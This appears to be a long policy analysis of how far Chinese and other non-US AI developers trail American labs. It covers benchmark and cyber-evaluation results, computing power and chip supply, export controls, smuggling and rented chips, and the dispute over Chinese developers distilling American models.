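The tie in mathematics shows little about the limits of either model, because CAISI's problems come from competitions for strong high-school students and most leading models now solve nearly all of them. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three competitions when CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai, and 5 to 10% lower without it. K3 was far behind the best American models on the much harder FrontierMath problems, so China's closeness in competition mathematics probably doesn't extend to research mathematics.

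The gap in the sciences also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Opus 4.8. Scores differ more on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. DeepSeek reported 37.7% for V4 Pro, compared with 44.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The developers' claims and the independent results differ most on coding. DeepSeek reported a rating of 3,206 for V4 Pro on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, slightly above GPT-5.4's 3,168. Contest problems are short and have a clear right answer. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole command-line program in another programming language, then checks the new version with hidden tests. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, no better than V4 Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%. Because PortBench is private and its tasks are long, it is unclear whether the Chinese models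 do worse because the test is unfamiliar or because the tasks are long.

Results on agentic tasks are mixed. K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, which is the best independent result for a Chinese model on such tasks and a large improvement on its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, which scored 816. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, V4 Pro scored 67.9% to GPT-5.5's 82.7%. K3 was also well behind at attacking a network.

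In that test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers, a job that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

UK AISI / CAISI also tested whether models could turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome in this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none.

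Cyber was one of the fields where China was furthest behind in scores, but not in months. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. AISI found a gap of four months on short cyber tasks and almost seven on simulated network attacks, though it considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

These results are compatible because American cyber ability rose unusually quickly in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US had been at GLM-5.2's level as recently as February, so the gap was short when measured by how long ago American models were at that level. By June, however, the best American models were far above it. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the April jump, which could take them considerably longer.

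Some later results suggest that Chinese models have improved at cybersecurity. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cyber abilities. The company said GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). In October, 박 reported that a DeepSeek model ranked second overall in a cybersecurity evaluation. One ranking and a developer's own claim are weaker evidence than the tests by CAISI and AISI, particularly because Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 had been too favorable, but they are a reason not to treat the July results as current.

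### How the lag has changed since 2023

China's lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024. Under Epoch AI's method, it had narrowed to about four months by July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 145.3 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March, and OpenAI's o3 had exceeded Qwen3's score in April.

The gap then widened again. In Epoch AI's data, the leading Chinese releases of the following months (Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2) all scored between 144.6 and 145.3, while Gemini 3 Pro raised the American record to 154.0 in November. By the end of December, the best Chinese score was more than eight months behind the US, double the lag five months earlier.

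China's lag shrinks on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. Estimates that analysts make at a release, such as those for K3, therefore tend to be shorter than an average over all days, such as Epoch AI's seven months. The expected lag on an arbitrary future date is also longer than the release-day estimates suggest.

In 2026, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six. The lag fell to about five months in July with K3, but by November the Epoch AI estimate that Ahmed cites was back at six to seven. The backward-looking gap is much shorter than in early 2024, but since mid-2025 it has ranged from about four to nine months with no clear trend.

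The lag may have narrowed in cyber. AISI's internal tests found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026. This is the best evidence of recent narrowing, because AISI did both sets of tests. The range for open-weight models in general has changed less. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used data from outside the institute, put it at four to eight months in December 2025.

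The US leaders kept improving throughout this period, so Chinese developers had to improve at about the same average speed to stay half a year behind. That is rapid progress, but it does not necessarily narrow the gap. Qian notes that people in Washington nevertheless keep describing China as "catching up."

### Mistral and France

France's Mistral AI is the strongest developer outside the US and China that does not belong to an American company. Its Mistral Large 4 model, released in autumn 2026, scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index that October, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

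Mistral's 38 appears to date from early October, before the change to version 5 at the end of that month. Opus 5.5 also scored 58 on the previous version, so the 20-point gap is probably a fair comparison. Mistral's 38 is not comparable with K3.1 Pro's 46, which comes from version 5.

Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3, between two Chinese models, the August edition of DeepSeek V4 Pro (36) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 (40), and six points below K3 and GLM-5.3. France is therefore behind China's best, but roughly level with some of the better-known Chinese developers.

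Comparing Mistral Large 4 with K3 gives a rough minimum for its lag, but not an exact number of months. The ECI places K3 between American models from February and March 2026. If Mistral Large 4 would also rank below K3 on the ECI, then in October it was at least seven or eight months behind the US.

An older result supports the same conclusion. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on the ECI, about the same as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released more than six months earlier. Chinese models had already reached 139 by then. But Medium 3 was not Mistral's largest model, and the 90% interval for its score is wide, from 124.9 to 136.5.

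### The UK, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan, India, Israel and Canada

The UK's position depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. The company has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but it belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. Epoch AI lists its models under both the UK and the US. By that count, Gemini 3 Pro gave the UK a share of the highest ECI score in the world at the end of 2025. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, eight points behind Opus 5.5. Without Google's money and chips, the UK would still have excellent researchers but no frontier developer.

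The other countries also have developers, most of which have published the weights of their main models. The best known include the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, LG and Upstage in South Korea, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI in Japan, Sarvam in India, AI21 Labs in Israel and Cohere in Canada. Their models are often built for particular purposes, such as working better in Korean, Japanese or Indian languages, or running inside companies that want to keep their data private, and a general capability index reflects little of this.

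In September 2026, the five best open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index were all Chinese, and the fifth scored 36. Any open-weight model from these countries that the company had tested therefore scored at most 36, at least 17 points below the US leaders. By the same reasoning as for Mistral, this suggests that these countries are more than six months behind, and most of them probably much more. A separate estimate for each country would be falsely precise.

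### Which states could reach the frontier without US firms

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than training one that is some way behind. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1, two of the leading Chinese models of 2025, each took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released the same year, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative.

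A country with 2,000 chips like those in the earlier example could complete a training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days, but a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take almost 20 years. Even with 20,000 chips, the larger run would take about two years, and the most advanced models would have improved by then. These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers.

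By this standard, France, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the richer Gulf states could probably each pay for a model like the Chinese ones of 2025. India and Israel might too, if they concentrated their resources on one project. None appears able to train a frontier model in 2026 without American companies. They all depend on American-designed chips, mainly Nvidia's, and China is the only country besides the US with a large AI chip industry.

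Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have huge state investment funds and cheap energy, but they have had to import much of their expertise and hardware. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model on Amazon's cloud in 2023. The training run took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated as 6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens. That was less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. The Gulf states could probably expand their computing power faster than the other states considered here, but only while the US let them import the chips.

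A shortage of researchers is unlikely to hold back the UK, Canada, Israel or France. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, yet it stayed within months of the frontier. Keeping researchers is harder, because smaller countries compete for them with American companies, which can offer more computing power for experiments and much higher pay. American companies offer about eight times what Chinese developers do.

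South Korea and Japan have large industrial companies, capital and important positions in the chip supply chain. South Korean companies, for example, make much of the advanced memory in AI chips. These strengths give both countries some bargaining power over the US and China, but neither South Korea nor Japan has used them to build a frontier model.

Without training its own model, a country can run a Chinese open-weight model that is only months behind the best US models. Measured by the models they can use, Japan and Canada are about as far behind the US as the best open-weight model is, even if their own developers are much further behind.

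## The gap in computing power

Wang estimates in his Freedom Frequency essay that the US has roughly seven times as much computing power as China. The ratio is somewhat larger for each country's biggest data center, and many times larger for its biggest known training run.

### Chips, data centers and training runs

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. This measure leaves out memory, the connections between chips and software quality, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, which have less mature software.

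Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a count of where the world's AI chips have gone, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about seven to one, the same as Wang's figure. The sixteenfold advantage that 80,000 Hours cites is hard to reconcile with this count, because it would leave China with only 4.5% of the world total.

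China's share is less certain than the US share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million. If 72% of that was in the US, the US had about 12.3 million, or about six times as much as China.

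But Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of this calculation stays the same, the American advantage is almost eight to one at the low end and about four to one at the high end.

The size of the largest single data center also matters, because a training run works best when its chips are close together. The largest by computing power is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. A larger Chinese site, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 123,000, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). It runs on Huawei chips, and its user may be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Colossus 2 is more than nine times as large as this site.

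Alibaba's Zhangbei site could have slightly more computing power than VNET's or much less. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about 130,000 H100 equivalents. A later copy of the data, hosted by Globaia, lists about 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips there. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so these chips would amount to about 32,000 H100 equivalents. Sites that Epoch AI has missed could also change the comparison. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its site data covers 44% of the world's AI computing power.

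Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use to train their models. Epoch AI's largest published estimate is still 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which is speculative. Outsiders have no reliable figures for the closed models of 2026, some of which probably used more computing power than that.

Estimates for Chinese open-weight models are better because their developers often publish the two numbers that the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D requires. Most of these models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token. N is then the number of active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text:

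6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the chips could have performed 10^25 operations in that time. If the estimate is right, they ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is plausible and so supports the estimate. Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10^24 for V3.1, a later version with additional training, is also consistent with it. But the formula leaves out most post-training, so its results could be far too low for newer models that rely heavily on post-training.

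| Measure | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Largest data center, autumn 2026 (H100 equivalents) | About 1.2 million | About 123,000 | More than 9 |
| Largest training run among Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | About 125 |

The last ratio is the least reliable. If the estimate for Grok 4 were three times too high, the ratio would fall to about 40. The ratio also reflects the training runs companies chose to do in 2025, and China's hardware could support much larger ones in 2026. A developer using the whole VNET site for 90 days at 30% of peak speed could do a run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming a peak of 10^15 operations per second for each H100 equivalent. That is almost 90 times as much as DeepSeek V3 and more than half of the estimate for Grok 4. Colossus 2, at 40% of peak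 speed, could do about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time.

Neither run is likely in practice, because developers also need chips for other work. But a Chinese training run of 10^26 FLOP now looks physically possible.

### China's own chips

Chinese developers use domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Huawei is the largest domestic supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The Ascend chips are also much slower. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which is two generations old. Huawei's 2026 output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power.

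Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), testimony to a House committee, cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. About half of those sales were Huawei's. Even if the other companies together produced as much computing power as Huawei, China's total would still be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

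One limit on Chinese chip production is access to the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to draw fine lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use an older type of machine and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

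Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but he thinks commercial use is probably years away. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

The other limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it forecasts for the year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

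Chan considers manufacturing capacity the main bottleneck in the near term, whereas Epoch AI thinks it is memory. In Epoch AI's model, the problem changes as Chinese memory production grows. The model compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM:

Nvidia's advantage = advantage in usable memory × advantage in computing power per unit of memory

The gap is 73 × 2.7, or almost 200, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, in 2028. China catches up considerably in memory, but much of that gain is lost because Nvidia's processors improve faster than Huawei's.

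On this forecast, Huawei makes about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output and hardly more than it makes now with foreign memory. This estimate is low because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with ordinary memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

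Huawei partly compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it plans systems with 8,192. This helps only if the software can divide the work so that distant chips rarely need to exchange data. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

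That failure may be a poor guide to later attempts. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but to accept the extra cost of domestic chips when they cannot get Western ones.

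### Legal imports and the H200

In October 2022, the US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to all buyers in China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied. DeepSeek used one of these chips, the H800, for V3 and its later reasoning model, R1 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The rules therefore made training in China more expensive but did not stop it.

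In December 2025, the Trump administration reversed course and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the licensing policy requires exporters to show that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped as of that month, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The numbers became public on November 19, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records.

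If the approved chips had shipped and nearly all of them were H200s, they would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026, and added more than 40% to China's stock of computing power at the end of 2025. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a larger case, in which the US exports three million H200s in 2026. China would then gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

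US policy is only part of the reason Chinese developers lack Nvidia chips. Wang notes that Beijing also restricts the chips because it wants companies to buy Chinese ones. If Beijing lifted its restrictions while Washington kept issuing licenses, the gap in computing power could narrow faster than any forecast for Huawei suggests.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates the scale of chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on their sale in China. The first estimate starts from allegations of diverted shipments in 2024 and 2025, then adjusts for false or exaggerated claims and for unreported cases. The second starts from the number of dealers in China and how many chips they sell. The two estimates overlap substantially, which makes the overall size more credible, but they are not fully independent because they use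 some of the same sources.

Trade statistics are a separate sign of possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, so the gap does not prove smuggling on that scale.

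Chinese developers can also rent chips in a third country without importing anything. China's 10% share of world computing power excludes these chips because it counts only those located in China. Epoch AI's June data put the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Malaysia at about 280,000 H100 equivalents, more than twice as many as the VNET site. The data do not name the campus's users, and American companies also rent in the region, so it would be wrong to add the whole campus to China's total. Still, a Chinese developer could train a larger model on part of such a site than it could at home.

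The US government acted against both the smuggling and the renting of restricted chips in November 2026. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on the renting of restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later, it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which subjects them to export restrictions. One of them, Singapore-based Megaspeed, is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will also require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

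Congress may go further. As of December 1, members were circulating revised text for the annual defense bill that drew on several chip bills. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill, but Congress had not passed it. Johnson can support chip restrictions while opposing an AI moratorium because the restrictions slow only China.

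Such a law would make the policy harder to reverse, but enforcement would still be difficult. Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to The New York Times, and the listing did not come until about a year later.

### Why a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of only months

The hardware gap can also be expressed as a length of time. According to Stanford HAI, world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If US capacity has grown at the same rate, the US had as much as China has now

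log(7) / log(3.3) ≈ 1.6 years ago

or about 20 months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year for the computing power of newly sold chips since 2024. At that rate, the answer is about 25 months.

The gap between the largest data centers is similar. The largest American data center passed 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and reached 200,000 in February 2025, so the VNET site was 21 to 26 months behind in November 2026. China is therefore about two years behind in hardware but only about half a year behind in models.

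Diminishing returns to training compute do not explain this difference, because the calculation already includes them. They reduce a sevenfold advantage in compute to about 0.85 of a step in capability, if each step takes ten times as much compute. But if computing power alone determined capability, a country two years behind in chips would still be about two years behind in models.

Much of the American computing power does not go into frontier models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they use or rent out much of it for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that a lot of the world's capacity is not used by the top developers. Those developers also need chips to serve their customers. Chinese companies earn much less revenue, which suggests that they serve far fewer paying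 users, but revenue is an imperfect guide to chip use because their prices are lower.

This explanation has limits. China also divides its chips among many companies and uses, and it has less to divide. The 125-fold difference between the largest known runs of 2025 suggests that the leading American developers could concentrate more computing power on a single model than Chinese developers could.

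A more important reason is probably that a follower needs less computing power than the pioneer did. Chan says China is close behind because of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented overseas and distillation. The estimate of China's stock already includes smuggled chips, and rented chips could narrow the hardware gap somewhat, but neither is likely to account for a year and a half. Better methods and learning from American models have to explain most of the rest.

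The advantage in computing power may also take time to show up in models. Chinese developers bought legal Nvidia chips for years after the first controls and had a stockpile of foreign memory until 2026. Wang says the gap in computing power is still widening. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the US had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. That count is not directly comparable with the newer one, which covers all AI chips, but the estimates for Huawei and the loss of foreign memory both support Wang's view. If he is right, the lag in models could grow in 2027 even if US policy does not change.

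Planned data centers do not clearly show this yet. Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100 equivalents at the VNET site in the third quarter of 2027, while the largest American site should have about 2 million by that October. The ratio between the two would fall to about five. But the US passed 370,000 in October 2025, so the time gap would still be almost two years.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest training runs could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years if they kept growing at the current rate. That is more than China's entire estimated stock at the end of 2025.

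### Electricity and the balance after 2030

China has a large advantage in electricity. Wang writes that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the US. It also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the US has none. According to Chan, China added over 540 gigawatts in 2025, although about 80% of that was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their full capacity.

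China's less efficient chips offset some of this advantage. The VNET site needs 221 megawatts for its 123,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.8 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. A site with as much computing power as Colossus 2 would therefore need about 2.1 gigawatts if it used the same Huawei chips as VNET. That is only 0.4% of the generating capacity China added in 2025, but the site would also need chips equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei makes in a year.

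The US could eventually run short of power. Chan cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 and about 9% of the country's electricity. If power plants and grid connections don't keep up with demand, American companies could own chips they cannot run, and buying more would add little to the US lead.

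Electricity could change the ranking only if China also solved its chip problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks that after 2030 China could build its own EUV machines while the US runs short of power, and sees a serious chance of China overtaking the US in both computing power and AI. Wang used to think China's long-term position was stronger, but he now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to become competitive. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of AI computing power, measured by electricity use, will rise only modestly, from about 11% to 15% by 2031.

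A shift toward China therefore seems possible in the 2030s but unlikely before then, unless the US relaxes its export controls or loses access to Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

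## How followers catch up with the leader

China is about two years behind the US in chips but only about half a year behind in models, largely because a follower can start with the ideas that worked and needs fewer resources than a leader who also had to try the ones that failed. scaling01 gives this as one possible reason for China's rapid progress, since followers can already see the general direction for improvement from the frontier.

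Knowing that a method exists can help followers even when the leader keeps it secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI kept the training method secret, so DeepSeek had to find one itself, but it released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later.

A follower can also learn from published research, open weights, the leader's products and former employees, and stolen files.

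### Published research and open weights

Almost all current language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The leading American companies now have strong reasons to publish less. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, lists training know-how, infrastructure design and the composition of training data among their trade secrets. Chinese developers often publish detailed technical reports along with their models' weights, so a Chinese company can learn a great deal from its domestic competitors.

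American companies learn from Chinese ones too. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularizing very large mixture-of-experts models, though it did not invent the design, and with helping to spread step-by-step reasoning. Both techniques are now standard in frontier models. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American startup Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

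Jin and colleagues looked for evidence of AI exchange between the US and China in software repositories, research papers and patents. Chinese developers used American open models extensively, and researchers at American companies worked with Chinese models. Chinese models rarely appear in US patents, but companies may have legal and political reasons for leaving them out.

The same study found that Chinese developers turned to open software when the US government tightened its controls. Around major US policy events, weekly forks (copies that developers make to build on) rose by 0.143 per China-linked repository and 0.012 per US-linked repository. Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save computing power. Both findings are correlations, and other causes could have contributed.

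Nobody has estimated how many months American papers and open models take off China's lag. But the strongest open-weight models are already Chinese, so a Chinese developer could still build on those if it were cut off from every new American paper and open model.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation usually means training a model on a stronger model's answers, but a developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese developers who distill American models against the owners' terms of use, often through fake accounts or resellers.

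In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs," according to Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax 11 days later. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

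Anthropic later added Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP. The company's largest figure, almost 200 million exchanges, appears in *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Announced in 2026 |
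|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June |
| Several, possibly including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai | Almost 200 million | September |

Three US security agencies made the broadest accusation in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the five companies in the table and a sixth, StepFun. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it.

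China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the US claims a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the country's progress came from its own scientific strength, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry replied that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models." The accused companies have said less, but Moonshot told Chinese media that changes to K3's architecture, not distillation, were the reason it improved, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

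### Evidence that Chinese developers distill American models

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The underlying records are not public, and SCSP treats the counts as unverified allegations. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and uses the accusations to argue for stricter export controls.

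According to the agencies' advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train later versions of its models, so the accusation may still be right, but the advisory is not a reliable account of how DeepSeek made the original R1.

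Evidence of distillation also comes from China. According to GSMinfo, Reuters journalists analyzed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay, cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese developers from building their own data pipelines. Together with the companies' accusations, this evidence makes it very likely that some Chinese developers distill American models on a large scale, but it doesn't establish how much they gain from it.

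### How much distillation contributes

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped a developer. Anthropic attributed almost 90 times as many to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet the two companies' best models had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. The counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and an exchange can be a single sentence or a long programming task.

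The exchanges contain little text compared with the data used in pre-training. If each of the roughly 16.5 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count had 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 80 billion tokens, or about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. At the same length, 200 million exchanges would come to about 7%. But post-training uses far less text, and carefully chosen answers from a stronger model could make a large difference at that stage.

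Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, makes the same distinction. He told VOA that measures against distillation would soon affect some Chinese developers' post-training and the smaller releases between flagship models, while limits on rented computing power would affect the large pre-training runs that flagships need. K3 fits this view. The advisory says Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out, so that data could hardly have shaped the pre-training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

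The timing of China's progress is also evidence against distillation being the main cause. SCSP's chart of ECI scores shows the US lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns they describe from late 2024 at the earliest, so most of the narrowing came before those campaigns, and the lead grew while they were under way. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and without distillation the lead might have grown even more. SCSP warns that the narrowing does not establish what caused it.

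scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of the gains but that nobody outside the companies knows how much. He suggests testing Chinese models on dangerous cyber and biological tasks. American companies block many such answers, so distillation should help less there than in ordinary programming. GLM-5.2's weak results in simulated cyberattacks were consistent with this, though they could also reflect benchmark tuning.

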